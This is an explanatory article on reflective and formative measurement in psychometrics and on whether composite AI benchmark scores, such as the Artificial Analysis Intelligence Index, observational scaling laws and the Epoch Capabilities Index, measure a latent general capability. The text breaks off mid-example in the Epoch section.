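# Reflective and formative measurement, and whether general AI capability is a latent trait

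## What is the difference between a reflective and a formative measure?

Reflective and formative measurement are two ways of relating observed scores to the attribute a researcher wants to study. In reflective measurement, the attribute causes the scores, as an infection causes both a fever and a cough. In formative measurement, the scores together make up the attribute, as the prices of a basket of goods make up a cost-of-living index. The distinction developed in the social sciences. When Charles Spearman introduced factor analysis in 1904, he treated intelligence as the cause of people's test results, and most later work in psychometrics, the science of mental measurement, implicitly kept that assumption. The sociologist Hubert Blalock separated "cause" indicators from "effect" indicators in 1964, and the terms "reflective" and "formative" entered the literature through marketing research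 in 1982.

The same question arises in AI testing, where developers and analysts often combine a model's scores on many benchmarks into one number for its general capability. That number could be an estimate of something that produces the scores, or only a total of them. The arithmetic can be the same either way. But if the number estimates a common cause, we have a reason to expect a high-scoring model to do well on tests it hasn't taken, and the exact choice of benchmarks matters little. If it is only a total, the choice of benchmarks determines what the number means.

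A construct is the attribute a researcher wants to measure, such as intelligence or general capability. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) counts any capability of a language model as a construct, because nobody can measure it directly, as one can measure height. An indicator is an observed score used to measure a construct. Edwards and Bagozzi (2000), in *On the Nature and Direction of Relationships Between Constructs and Measures*, insist that the indicator is the score itself, not the questionnaire or exam that yielded it. In AI the indicator is usually a score on a benchmark, which *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) defines as a dataset paired with a scoring metric. A latent variable is an unobserved quantity that a statistical model infers from the indicators and that represents the construct in the model's equations.

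### The two equations

The reflective model has one equation for each indicator:

xᵢ = λᵢ ξ + εᵢ

Here xᵢ is the score on indicator i, and ξ (xi) is the latent variable. The loading λᵢ (lambda) is how much the score changes when ξ rises by one unit. εᵢ (epsilon) is error specific to this indicator, such as lucky guesses or a badly worded question. In the basic model, the errors are unrelated to ξ and to one another.

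The formative model has a single equation, with the latent variable on the left:

η = Σ γᵢ xᵢ + ζ

Now η (eta) is the latent variable, and the indicators xᵢ are its inputs. The coefficient γᵢ (gamma) is the weight of indicator i, Σ means that the weighted indicators are added up, and ζ (zeta) is the disturbance, which covers everything else that determines η. Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2026) apply both equations to AI evaluation in *Position*, adding only an intercept to each.

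The standard example of a formative construct is socioeconomic status, whose indicators are education, income and occupation. A pay rise increases a person's status, but that higher status doesn't give them another year of schooling, so causation runs from the indicators to the construct.

Edwards and Bagozzi rightly qualify this example by distinguishing a survey answer about years of schooling from the schooling itself. People misremember, clerks miscode, and the answer comes after the schooling is over. Education causes the answer, with some error, which is a reflective relation, and education rather than the answer causes status. One measure can therefore involve both directions of causation, at different levels. The same could be true of AI. A score on a mathematics benchmark may reflect a narrow skill with some error, even if the general number computed from it and a dozen other scores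 is only a total.

The two equations have very different consequences for how indicators correlate. Take three reflective indicators with loadings of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, and scale everything to a variance of 1. Since the errors are unrelated, ξ is all that any two indicators have in common, and their correlation is the product of their loadings:

- 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72
- 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.63
- 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56

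There is no freedom left. Anyone who accepts the model and the loadings must accept these three correlations.

Coefficients of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7 in the formative equation would imply nothing of the kind. The indicators could correlate strongly, weakly, negatively or not at all, because the equation concerns what they do to η and is silent on how they relate to each other. Bollen and Bauldry (2011), in *Three Cs in Measurement Models*, give exposure to stress as an example, with changing jobs, divorce and moving home among its indicators. Each adds to the stress a person is exposed to, whether or not people who divorce also tend to change jobs. (Formative indicators may also happen to correlate just as reflective ones would, so correlations alone are a shaky guide to which model is right.)

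### Five conventional rules

Bollen and Bauldry trace the wide interest in such indicators to a 1991 paper by Kenneth Bollen and Richard Lennox. Bollen and Lennox checked five rules that researchers commonly followed when choosing indicators against the equations. None held without qualification, and several are bad advice when the indicators cause the construct.

The best-known rule is that the indicators of a construct should correlate positively with one another, which is called internal consistency. This follows from the equation for reflective indicators if all the loadings are positive, but it has no basis for causal indicators. Divorce and moving home can both be indicators of exposure to stress even if they are uncorrelated. Cronbach's alpha, the usual statistic for internal consistency, therefore does not show how good a measure made of causal indicators is.

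Earlier writers disagreed about how high the correlations between indicators should be. Paul Horst preferred high correlations, while Raymond Cattell thought moderate ones best. In the reflective model, higher correlations require higher loadings, and so less error, which favours Horst's view provided that a single construct lies behind the indicators. The formative model doesn't specify how high the correlations should be, but very high ones make it difficult to separate the indicators' contributions. If education and income rose and fell almost together, for example, it would be very hard to tell from data how much each contributes to status.

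Another rule is that validity depends on how well the indicators sample the construct's domain. This matters less for reflective indicators of a single construct, because any indicator with a decent loading carries information about the same ξ. Causal indicators, however, must cover the whole construct. *Proportional structural effects of formative indicators* (Franke, Preacher and Rigdon, 2008) calls for a census of indicators, quoting Bollen and Lennox's reason that "omitting an indicator is omitting a part of the construct".

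Researchers also expect indicators of one construct to correlate more with each other than with indicators of another construct. This can fail even when every indicator is reflective and the measurement model is correct. Suppose two constructs correlate at 0.8. The first has two indicators with loadings of 0.9 and 0.5, so they correlate at 0.45. The second has an indicator with a loading of 0.9, which correlates with the first construct's stronger indicator at 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.9, or about 0.65. The correlation across constructs is then higher than the correlation within the first. For causal indicators, there is no reason to expect the pattern at all, because the measurement model does not explain their correlations with one another.

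The last rule allows a researcher to replace the latent variable with a weighted sum of its indicators. In the reflective case, the sum includes the indicators' errors. ξ accounts for about 84 percent of the variance in an unweighted sum of the three indicators above, and error accounts for the rest, so the sum is a fair estimate of ξ. Adding more indicators of the same kind would improve it. In the formative case, the sum omits ζ, so it equals the construct only if ζ is zero. Repeating the same measurements more carefully does not recover ζ.

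### Dropping an indicator

Removing the weakest of the three reflective indicators, which has a loading of 0.7, leaves the share of the total's variance that comes from ξ at about 84 percent. Removing the strongest instead lowers the share to 72 percent, which makes the total noticeably less precise. But the two remaining indicators keep their loadings and still correlate at 0.56, and their total still estimates the same ξ.

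Now take two invented people and an equally weighted index of socioeconomic status, with each indicator in standard deviations from the average.

| | Education | Income | Occupation | All three | Without education |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person A | 1.5 | −0.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.0 |
| Person B | −0.5 | 1.5 | 0.3 | 1.3 | 1.8 |

Removing education from the index moves A from above B to far below B. The index now measures only income and occupation, which is a different construct even if it keeps the old name. The change in ranking is therefore not an error, and more data would not reverse it.

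The practical danger is treating a formative measure as if it were reflective. Kruasom (2026), in *Reflective, formative, hybrid, and composite measurement models in social science research*, describes a researcher who starts with a broad set of causal indicators, drops those with weak statistical relationships, and reports the highly correlated remainder as a reliable scale. The statistics look better at each step while the construct gets narrower. Kruasom calls this construct drift.

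### Causal indicators and composite indicators

So far "formative" has covered two things that Bollen's later work separates. The difference lies in ζ.

Causal indicators affect a latent variable without fully determining it, so the latent variable has its own disturbance. Bollen and Bauldry use the example of perceived health, with answers from 483 people in the 1991 American General Social Survey. Illness serious enough for a visit to the doctor, and a recent period in hospital or with a disability, plausibly change how healthy people feel, but two people with the same medical history can feel quite differently about their health. Bollen and Bauldry therefore treat these events as causal indicators and keep the disturbance. They treat socioeconomic status the same way if it is defined as a person's overall standing in a society's system of stratification, because education, income and occupational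 prestige all affect that standing and other things may too.

Composite indicators form an exact sum, and the disturbance is zero:

C = Σ wᵢ xᵢ

The coefficient is written w, for weight, instead of γ because it helps define a sum rather than describing an effect. In the income example, γ is how much status changes when income rises by a given amount and the rest is held fixed. Bollen and Bauldry's example of a weighted sum combines age, sex and race so that a researcher can compare the joint influence of demographics with that of education. The three have little in common beyond being demographic, and the researcher could as well have included education in the sum. Edwards and Bagozzi avoid the word "cause" for formative measures in general for a related reason, which is that some of these relationships are matters of definition.

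Causal coefficients should stay roughly the same whichever outcome the construct predicts, apart from changes of scale and sampling error, while composite weights can change with every outcome. Franke and colleagues show such a change in data on 331 films, where the power of a film's stars, director and producer formed a construct called personnel attractiveness. When the construct predicted the number of cinema screens in the first two weeks, the coefficient was 0.20 for stars and 0.12 for directors. When it predicted box office takings, the coefficient was 0.14 for stars and 0.20 for directors. Sampling error may account for some of this difference. But if the reversal is real, "personnel attractiveness" means something slightly different in each analysis, and either the coefficients are composite weights or the causal model is misspecified.

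This also affects how a measure can be judged. Bollen (2011), in *Evaluating Effect, Composite, and Causal Indicators in Structural Equation Models*, argues that validity matters mainly for causal indicators, which either influence the construct or do not. A composite can be judged by whether it is useful for a given purpose. As Kruasom points out, errors in the components carry over into the composite, even when the sum is exact.

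A plain average over benchmarks is a composite by construction, and its weights are often accidental. MMLU, a multiple-choice exam for language models that covers many school and university subjects, has 1,763 questions on law and 303 on chemistry. Sühr and colleagues point out that a simple average over all questions therefore favours models that are good at law, although nobody has a prior reason to think law is a better indicator of general intelligence. This imbalance could be fairly harmless in a reflective measure, since both subjects would measure the same ability. In a composite, however, law counts for almost six times as much as chemistry in the definition of what MMLU measures.

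People who publish such averages rarely present them as just rules for combining scores. Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026) argue in *AI Cartography* that a leaderboard ranking is implicitly a claim about latent capability, because differences in the composite score are supposed to correspond to differences in what the models can do. They pair the common ways of adding up scores with matching latent-variable models, and the members of each pair differ in causal direction. They also prove that, if items depend on more than one ability, two AI models can have the same total score but different abilities. For example, one might be strong in mathematics and weak at following instructions, and the other the reverse.

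### Factor analysis and principal component analysis

Researchers who want something less arbitrary than an average usually use one of two statistical methods. Both take a table of correlations and return a few numbers, called loadings, for each indicator. Software often offers the two methods side by side, but they are based on different equations.

Factor analysis fits the reflective equation. It splits each indicator's variance into a part it shares with the other indicators through the factor and a part specific to itself. If an indicator has a loading of 0.7, the factor accounts for 49% of its variance (0.7 squared) and error for the other 51%. Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the weighted sum of the indicators that keeps as much of their total variance as possible, without separating shared from specific variance. *From Benchmarks to Skills* (2025), which compares the two methods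 for benchmark data, explains the difference in terms of the correlation matrix. Factor analysis models only the off-diagonal entries, which are the correlations between different indicators, while PCA uses the whole matrix, including the diagonal of ones that represents each indicator's full variance.

Edwards and Bagozzi group PCA with the formative model that has no disturbance term. The component is a sum of the observed scores, so it includes any error in them.

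Factor analysis of the three correlations from the earlier example (0.72, 0.63 and 0.56) recovers the loadings that generated them, 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, and the factor accounts for 65 percent of the total variance. PCA on the same correlations gives a first component with loadings of about 0.90, 0.88 and 0.83, and that component accounts for 76 percent. The weakest indicator's loading rises the most, because the component includes variance that the indicator shares with no other. Researchers often confuse the two methods. Sühr and colleagues, who are otherwise strict about measurement, use PCA to estimate what they call the factor loadings of a personality test. The confusion matters little when there are many indicators with high loadings, because the two methods then give similar results. But with a few noisy benchmarks, a large first component overstates how much the benchmarks have in common.

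In confirmatory factor analysis, the researcher states beforehand which indicators load on which factors, then checks whether the factors leave any correlation between the indicators unexplained. Hardy and colleagues prefer it to PCA because this hypothesis can turn out false. Kruasom cautions that a good fit does not prove the factor exists, since other causal structures can produce much the same correlations. PCA involves no hypothesis about causes, and it returns a first component even for three unrelated indicators, with about a third of the total variance.

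## Can correlations show that scores have a common cause?

Correlations can rule out a simple common cause, but they can't confirm one, because very different mechanisms produce the same correlations. Take the three reflective indicators with loadings of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, treat them as tests, and add a fourth test with a loading of 0.6. If one factor is all that the tests have in common, each correlation is again the product of two loadings:

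| | Test 2 | Test 3 | Test 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test 1 | 0.72 | 0.63 | 0.54 |
| Test 2 | | 0.56 | 0.48 |
| Test 3 | | | 0.42 |

There are three ways to split four tests into two pairs. Multiplying the correlations of the two pairs gives the same number each time:

- r₁₂ × r₃₄ = 0.72 × 0.42 = 0.3024
- r₁₃ × r₂₄ = 0.63 × 0.48 = 0.3024
- r₁₄ × r₂₃ = 0.54 × 0.56 = 0.3024

The products are equal because each contains all four loadings once. The difference between two such products is a tetrad difference, and here all the tetrad differences are zero. Spearman studied human mental tests, which nearly all correlate positively with one another. Psychologists call this pattern the positive manifold. Spearman explained it by a general factor, g, and tested for g by calculating tetrad differences throughout his tables of correlations, as Tredoux (2025) recounts.

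Real data can fail this test, but passing it proves much less than Spearman hoped. Suppose tests 3 and 4 are both vocabulary tests and correlate at 0.60 instead of 0.42. The first product rises to 0.432 while the others stay at 0.3024, and one factor with independent errors no longer explains the table.

### Thomson's sampling model

Godfrey Thomson, a British psychologist, started with dice experiments and developed a model with no general factor. In this model, the mind contains N small elements, which Thomson called bonds. He left open what they are. Some might be inherited, and others might be bits of knowledge or habits of thought. People differ in the strength of each bond, and the bonds are independent, so a person's strength in one doesn't predict their strength in another. Test i draws on a random subset of the bonds, including each one independently with probability pᵢ, and a person's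 score is the sum of their strengths in that subset.

If each element has a variance of 1, then on average:

- the variance of test i is pᵢN
- the covariance of tests i and j is pᵢpⱼN, since only shared elements contribute to it
- the correlation is therefore rᵢⱼ = pᵢpⱼN / √(pᵢN × pⱼN) = √(pᵢpⱼ)

If p is 0.81, 0.64, 0.49 and 0.36 for the four tests and there are 1,000 elements, test 1 uses about 810 elements and test 2 about 640. They share about 518, and dividing that by 720, the geometric mean of 810 and 640, gives a correlation of 0.72. This equals the product of the square roots of the two tests' probabilities, and the same rule holds for every pair. The four square roots are 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6, so the other five correlations also match the table, and every tetrad difference is zero.

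About 91 of the 1,000 elements end up in all four tests, but only by chance, and the fit of a single factor doesn't depend on them. If 20 tests each use a random half of the elements, the expected number common to all 20 is about 0.001. The tests still correlate at 0.5 with one another, and a single factor fits them perfectly.

These figures are averages over random draws, so any one draw will differ slightly from them. With 1,000 elements, the correlation between tests 1 and 2 would usually be within 0.02 of 0.72. More elements bring it closer, and *The Thomson Ability-Sampling Model* (2010), an online research note, points out that the match can be made as close as one likes. *Measuring mental capacity*, which fits a modern version of Thomson's model to test scores, likewise treats the two models as statistically indistinguishable, although they imply very different things about the brain.

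Tredoux objects that Thomson merely divided general ability into pieces, since any element can contribute to any test, and that the probabilities of contributing act as loadings. The objection is partly right. In Thomson's model, a person's total over all 1,000 elements correlates with test i at √pᵢ, which is the test's loading. With that total held fixed, the tests are uncorrelated on average. So g does have a counterpart in the model, but it is a composite.

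The two models predict different results when something changes. Suppose a course improves a few dozen elements. The total goes up a little, but scores rise only on the tests that use those elements. If g is a cause in Spearman's sense, raising it should raise all four scores.

Tredoux is also right that chance alone does not produce the pattern, although Thomson sometimes claimed it did. The tests have to draw independently from one pool. If verbal tests drew mainly on a verbal pool, the tetrad differences would not vanish. Thomson also never explained how a mind would divide a problem among hundreds of elements and combine the partial answers. That is a serious gap in a theory of thinking, but a counterexample only has to show that the correlations could have arisen without a common cause.

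*The Thomson Ability-Sampling Model* considers whether the geometry of the scores could distinguish the models. With four tests and one factor, people's expected scores all lie on a single line in four-dimensional space, because g determines all four. Thomson's model has no such constraint when there are more elements than tests. Noise would scatter the observed scores around the line. Averaging over repeated testing would reduce the noise, but it probably wouldn't distinguish the models, because Spearman also gave each test its own specific factor. If these factors are stable, they push people's averages off the line too.

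### Other explanations of human g

*A New Lease of Life for Thomson's Bonds Model of Intelligence* (Bartholomew, Deary and Lawn, 2009) mentions a third model besides Spearman's and Thomson's, the mutualism model that Han van der Maas and colleagues proposed in 2006. In this model, abilities start out separate and help one another grow. For example, a child with a large vocabulary learns more from books, and that knowledge makes new words easier to understand.

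A simplified version shows how this produces g. Each person has four independent starting capacities, K₁ to K₄, with equal variance. Each ability settles at its own capacity plus 0.2 times the sum of the other three abilities. Solving the four equations makes each ability proportional to 1.5 times its own capacity plus 0.5 times each of the other capacities. Any two abilities then correlate at 0.67. Because all six correlations are equal, the tetrad differences are again zero, this time without shared elements.

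VanderWeele and Batty (2020) prove a related result about factors rather than single abilities in *On the dimensional indeterminacy of one-wave factor analysis under causal effects*. When two sets of survey items load on two distinct factors, and at least one factor affects the other over time, in many settings a single factor eventually becomes enough to explain the associations among the items. In those settings, data from one point in time can't distinguish one factor from two that are causally related. Their example is anxiety and depression, since each plausibly contributes to the other.

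Process overlap theory, which Kristof Kovacs and Andrew Conway published in 2016, is closer to Thomson's model, but it identifies the elements more specifically. Mental tests draw on executive processes, such as controlling attention and holding information in mind, and on processes specific to words, numbers or shapes. A wide range of tests use the executive processes, so their scores correlate. These processes also act as a bottleneck, so someone who loses track of the intermediate steps will fail a spatial puzzle despite excellent spatial skills. Kovacs and Conway treat g as a result of this overlap.

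They also distinguish psychometric g from psychological g. Psychometric g is the factor that an analysis extracts from the correlations. Psychological g would be a general ability within the person that they use in every test. Nobody disputes that psychometric g exists, because the positive manifold is among the best-replicated findings in psychology. Psychological g is disputed, and only Spearman's account, of these four, requires it.

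Van der Maas, Kees-Jan Kan and Denny Borsboom argued in 2014 that if g has no counterpart within the person, an IQ score is an index of how well a set of mental abilities works, and the choice of tests helps to define that index. They endorsed the old quip that intelligence is what intelligence tests measure. Such an index can still predict school results or job performance very well. Few intelligence researchers have adopted formative models, however, and *Intelligence IS Cognitive Flexibility* links this to how entrenched reflective models are in the field.

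### Criteria for causation

Borsboom, Gideon Mellenbergh and Jaap van Heerden gave a causal definition of validity in 2004, under which a test is valid for measuring an attribute if the attribute exists and variation in it causes variation in the scores. High correlations with other tests are not part of the definition. A test of psychological g would be invalid if psychological g did not exist, however well the test predicted people's grades.

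The same psychologists had argued a year earlier that a latent variable in a model of differences between people can cause those differences, but that the model does not describe what happens within any one person (Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden, 2003). Even if differences in g explain why Ann outscores Bob, it doesn't follow that Ann's mind has a component called g that she uses to answer questions. Showing that would take a model of how she answers.

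Edwards and Bagozzi set out how a researcher might decide, before any factor analysis, whether a construct causes its indicators. Edwards and Bagozzi apply four conditions for causality:

- **Distinct entities.** The construct and the score must be different things. This fails if intelligence is by definition whatever a particular test measures.
- **Association.** The two must vary together. A researcher usually has to infer this from the correlations among several indicators.
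- **Temporal precedence.** The cause must come before the effect. In one experiment, people who received a switch that stopped electric shocks felt more in control, and a questionnaire given afterwards could record the change.
- **No rival explanation.** In a study of hospital employees, small gifts such as cookies changed the scores for job satisfaction, so the scores depended partly on mood.

When an experiment is impossible, Edwards and Bagozzi recommend a mental experiment, in which the researcher imagines a change in the construct and asks whether the score would change too. They admit that this relies on speculation. The method seems particularly weak for g, because Spearman and Thomson would have imagined different outcomes.

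Their six models are more useful, because they allow for relations other than "the construct causes the score" and the reverse:

| Model | Relation between construct and score | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Direct reflective | The construct causes the score | A settled attitude causes an answer in a survey |
| Direct formative | The score causes the construct | Reported income, treated as if it were income itself, raises status |
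| Indirect reflective | The construct causes something else, which causes the score | Dissatisfied employees think of quitting, and the survey asks about quitting |
| Indirect formative | The score causes something else, which causes the construct | Supportive incidents create social support, which affects depression |
| Spurious | Something else causes both | A divorce causes stress and a tick on a checklist of life events |
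| Unanalysed | They correlate for reasons that the model leaves open | A vocabulary score stands in for reasoning because the two correlate |

Edwards and Bagozzi apply the models to a widely used checklist of 43 life events. Some researchers had analysed it as a reflective measure of stress, and others had argued that it was formative. Edwards and Bagozzi conclude that it is neither, because the events cause both the stress and the answers.

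Items in a single questionnaire can also relate to the construct in different ways. The 15-item Organizational Commitment Questionnaire asks employees whether they share their organisation's values and whether they praise it to friends. Shared values plausibly cause commitment, while praise is an effect of it. Yet the questionnaire's developers concluded from factor analysis and internal consistency that it measured one underlying construct.

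### Testing whether a factor acts as a cause

Experiments and data on later outcomes can provide evidence about a common cause that correlations among the indicators can't. VanderWeele and Vansteelandt (2020), in *A statistical test to reject the structural interpretation of a latent factor*, distinguish two claims that researchers tend to conflate. The basic factor model consists only of the reflective equation. The structural model adds that the indicators affect nothing else, and that other variables affect them only through the factor. A good fit supports the basic model but isn't evidence for or against the structural one.

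The structural model has a consequence that researchers can check. Compare two groups, such as treated and untreated people, and write Δxᵢ for the difference between their average scores on indicator i. Then for any two indicators:

Δxᵢ / λᵢ = Δxⱼ / λⱼ

In the four-test example, a treatment that raises the factor by half a standard deviation must raise the scores by 0.45, 0.40, 0.35 and 0.30. If test 1 improves by 0.45 and test 4 doesn't change, some of the treatment's effect didn't go through the factor. The rule also holds outside experiments, for any other variable, including a later outcome such as death, even if other factors confound that variable's relation to the construct.

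VanderWeele and Vansteelandt applied the test to the Satisfaction with Life Scale, which asks people to rate five statements from 1 to 7. The scale has high internal consistency, and one factor seems to explain much of the variation in the answers. The data came from the US Health and Retirement Study. An earlier analysis of 12,998 participants in that study had linked higher ratings on four of the statements to a lower risk of dying over the next four years, with risk ratios from 0.72 to 0.85. The ratio for the fifth statement, "If I could live my life over, I would change almost nothing", was 0.98, which is practically no association.

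The fifth statement might have a weak association only because its loading is low, so the association alone is not decisive. The formal test takes the loadings into account, and it rejected the structural model with a p-value of about 10⁻¹¹. A second version, which doesn't require estimates of the loadings, also rejected it. What the scale measures does not behave like a single quantity that affects survival. VanderWeele and Vansteelandt still consider the scale useful as a summary of several aspects of satisfaction.

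Failing this test counts against a common cause but does not show which model is right. Passing it is only mild evidence for a common cause, although passes over many treatments and outcomes would add up. Narrow treatments are more informative than broad ones, because a broad treatment can have the same effect under either model. In Thomson's model, improving a random tenth of all the elements would raise test scores, in standard deviations, in proportion to √pᵢ, as a common cause would. But if coaching on one kind of problem raised every test score in proportion to the test's loading, that would count against Thomson's model.

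*Causal Inference for Experiments with Latent Outcomes* (2025) uses the same proportionality to estimate loadings. Its instrumental variable, meaning a source of variation that affects the scores only through the latent variable, is a randomly assigned treatment. The ratio of the treatment's effects on two tests then equals the ratio of their loadings. In the example, this ratio is 0.30/0.45, or 0.67, for tests 4 and 1. The correlations give the same ratio, since r₂₄/r₁₂ is 0.48/0.72. If the two estimates conflicted in real data, at least one assumption of the common-cause model would be false.

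A treatment that changes test scores without changing the factor can also change the factor structure. If many schools began to coach pupils for two tests out of ten, scores on those two would vary with coaching as well as with ability. A single factor might then no longer fit the ten tests, even if it had fitted them well before.

In *Constructed measures and causal inference*, VanderWeele (2020) argues that reflective and formative models both usually misdescribe what researchers measure. VanderWeele agrees with reflective models that something in the world gives rise to the scores, but rejects their assumption that it is a single quantity. Researchers do build the measure out of indicators, as formative models say, but VanderWeele thinks it is a mistake to treat that measure as the reality under study. In the case of intelligence, one of the paper's examples, something more complex than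 one general quantity produces the test answers, and the answers don't cause intelligence.

The formative side of the argument relies on data about social integration from 76,362 American nurses. An index added up marital status, close friends, community groups and attendance at religious services. The most integrated quarter had a 21 percent lower rate of coronary heart disease than the least integrated quarter, but only frequent religious attendance had a clear association with heart disease on its own. If the indicators affected health only through a single social integration variable, each of them should show some association. This example makes a good case for checking indicators one at a time, but it doesn't establish VanderWeele's broader claim that the underlying causes are "almost always" multidimensional, which depends more on general plausibility.

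A score can still have a causal interpretation when it depends on several underlying states. VanderWeele compares it to a treatment that comes in several versions. People can reach the same total in different ways, so the estimated effect of a higher total is an average over the mix of underlying states that go with it. Researchers can't tell from that average which of those states to change.

### The dispute over formative measurement

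Jeffrey Edwards treated formative measurement as potentially viable in his article with Bagozzi, but later argued in *The Fallacy of Formative Measurement* (2011) that researchers should abandon it. One of his objections is that a construct made of unlike parts has no clear meaning. Survey designers avoid asking for a single rating of an employee's task performance, dedication and helpfulness, because nobody can interpret the answer. Asking three separate questions and merging the scores brings back the same ambiguity.

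Edwards also points out that the indicators alone can't determine their own coefficients in the formative equation, because nobody observes η. To estimate the coefficients, a researcher has to add at least two reflective measures of η or of its effects. These added measures affect the coefficients, and therefore what the construct means. The changing coefficients in Franke and colleagues' film data illustrate the problem.

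The deepest objection to formative measurement is that indicators can't cause the construct. If they are parts of it, they aren't distinct from it, and a cause must be distinct from its effect. If they are only scores, they have no effect on it, since a survey answer about schooling can't raise anyone's status. Edwards proposes measuring each facet with reflective indicators, allowing for measurement error, and treating the facets as causes of the general construct. If the construct is nothing beyond its facets, he would drop it and study the facets together.

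*In Defense of Causal-Formative Indicators* (Bollen and Diamantopoulos, 2017) answers seven common criticisms of causal indicators, including that the constructs measured with them don't exist apart from the indicators and that the models assume error-free scores. Bollen and Diamantopoulos argue that critics often confuse causal indicators with composite ones, or treat problems that affect all indicators as if they were specific to causal ones.

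This answers much of the causal objection. A hospital stay is not part of how healthy a person feels, so it can be a cause of that feeling. Edwards' alternative also keeps an arrow from the facets to the general construct, so the two sides are closer than the word "fallacy" suggests. But the reply does not show that a composite can be a cause. If an IQ score is only an index, Edwards' objection still applies to anyone who explains a person's test results by their IQ.

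*Formative Constructs as Tailored Aggregates* proposes a more modest role for formative constructs, as aggregates that researchers tailor to a specific criterion, such as survival. On this view, it isn't a problem that the best weights for predicting survival differ from those for predicting income, but each purpose needs its own index.

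## What do general AI capability scores assume?

General AI capability scores treat benchmark results either as parts of a total or as effects of one underlying quantity. Weighted averages take the first approach, and the Epoch Capabilities Index takes the second. Observational scaling laws mix the two by computing totals and then using them in equations as if those totals produced other scores. Developers' descriptions of their scores don't reliably show which approach they use.

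### Weighted averages

The testing company Artificial Analysis publishes an Intelligence Index that averages nine evaluations. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* gives these weights for version 5.0.1:

| Category (25% each) | Evaluations |
|---|---|
| Knowledge work | AA-Briefcase 15%, AutomationBench-AA 5%, GDP.pdf 5% |
| Coding | FrontierCode 15%, Terminal-Bench 10% |
| Science | Terminal-Bench-Science 15%, CritPt 10% |
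| General | AA-Omniscience 15%, HLE-Diamond 10% |

This is a composite, and its formula does not refer to a common cause. But the company describes the result as a synthesis of "overall language model intelligence".

The weights involve judgements that no data could settle, such as how much credit a model should get for admitting ignorance. AA-Omniscience asks 3,000 factual questions. Accuracy on them makes up 10 percent of the index, and another 5 percent rewards a low hallucination rate, which depends on how often a model answers wrongly instead of admitting that it doesn't know. A model that cut this rate from 60 to 10 percent would gain 2.5 points on the index, as much as it would gain by raising its FrontierCode score by almost 17 points.

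Some of the weighting is less visible because it comes from how results are scaled. AA-Briefcase results start as Elo ratings, the kind used in chess, which Artificial Analysis converts by subtracting 500 and dividing by 2,000. Dividing by 1,000 instead would double the effect of every Elo point, though the official weight would still be 15 percent.

The total also hides differences between categories. *AA Intelligence Index*, a page in an online gallery of models, lists Mistral Large 4 with a total of 26.0. Its category scores are 40.6 for knowledge work, 18.9 for coding, 13.0 for science and 31.7 for general. A model with 26 in every category would get the same total but would be much worse for office work and better for science.

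The components also change over time. Version 4.0 averaged ten benchmarks and replaced three that the best models had largely mastered, according to *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks*. Replacing outdated indicators is routine for a reflective measure, but it changes the definition of a composite, so a score of 50 in one version does not represent the same achievement as a 50 in another.

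Artificial Analysis also publishes indexes for individual professions. Its *Capability Indexes Methodology* weights each capability by how often it comes up in the field's real tasks. The finance and accounting index, for example, gives 30 percent to multi-step knowledge work and 25 percent to business knowledge. These weights follow from what the index is for, whereas it is harder to say what purpose the general index's four equal weights serve.

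Dan Hendrycks and colleagues proposed another weighted average in *A Definition of AGI* (2025). They define artificial general intelligence as AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and as strong as those of a well-educated adult, and they score systems in ten domains, such as mathematics, working memory and visual processing. The domains come from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists built from decades of factor analyses of human test scores. Hendrycks and colleagues give each domain 10 percent of the total, rather than estimating how strongly each depends on a general factor, as a factor analyst would. The domains therefore come from a reflective theory, but the total is formative. GPT-4 scored 27 percent and GPT-5 scored 57 percent.

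When ten domain scores are added together, a high score in one domain can make up for a zero in another. GPT-5 scored zero on storing long-term memories. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that a system with 90 percent overall and zero in that domain would have a kind of amnesia. The warning is sensible, and it fits an overall score that is a total much better than one that measures a single trait. If one general ability were the main cause of all ten scores, a system at 90 percent should hardly ever score zero on one of them.

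### Observational scaling laws

An ordinary scaling law requires a developer to train a series of models of increasing size. Yangjun Ruan, Chris Maddison and Tatsunori Hashimoto avoided this cost in 2024 by using about 100 public models that already existed. Their observational scaling laws have three steps:

1. PCA reduces the models' scores on standard benchmarks to a few components. The first accounted for about 80 percent of the variance, and the first three together for about 97 percent.
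2. Within a model family, meaning models of different sizes that share a training recipe, the components rise roughly in a straight line with the logarithm of training compute. Families differ in slope and starting point, because some turn compute into performance more efficiently.
3. A weighted sum of the components goes through a logistic curve, which is S-shaped and stays between 0 and 100 percent, to predict the score on some other task.

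Ruan and colleagues fitted the curves to weaker models and checked them on stronger ones. The curves predicted performance on tasks where progress had seemed to come in sudden jumps. They also predicted GPT-4's performance on multi-step agent tasks from its scores on simpler benchmarks.

The first step produces composites. The third step predicts a score from the composite, as a reflective model would, but an equation can predict a score without describing what causes it.

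Suppose maths scores depend only on mathematical training data and coding scores only on code, and developers increase both kinds of data tenfold with each generation. The two scores will rise together. One component will capture nearly all the variance, and coding results will predict the next generation's maths results very well, even though no ability in the model contributes to both. Compute is arguably a common cause, but it is outside the model and affects the two skills separately. If a developer then adds only code, the higher coding score will raise the component score, which will wrongly predict an improvement in maths.

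The success of observational scaling laws is good evidence that scores have moved together in a regular way across the models studied. We can infer little from it about what would happen if a developer tried to improve only one skill.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The research organisation Epoch AI publishes the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which does put capability on the side of the cause. The method comes from Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, and its core is one equation:

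score = σ(α × (C − D))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is the benchmark's slope, which is how sharply scores rise with capability. σ is the logistic curve again. If capability equals difficulty, the expected score is 50 percent. With a slope of 1, the expected score is 73 percent when capability is one unit above difficulty, 88 percent when it is two units above, and 27 percent when it is one unit below.

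The equation resembles those of item response theory (IRT), which usually predicts success on a single question, or "item", from the test taker's ability and the question's difficulty. Here each item is a whole benchmark. Apart from the curve, this is the reflective equation from the first section, with the slope as the loading. Capability is the only property of a model in the equation, so any other property that affects its score counts as error.

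This structure makes it possible to compare models that have never taken the same test. Take two invented benchmarks, both with a slope of 1, and set the difficulty of the easy one to 0:

- Model P scores 50 percent on the easy benchmark, so its capability is 0.
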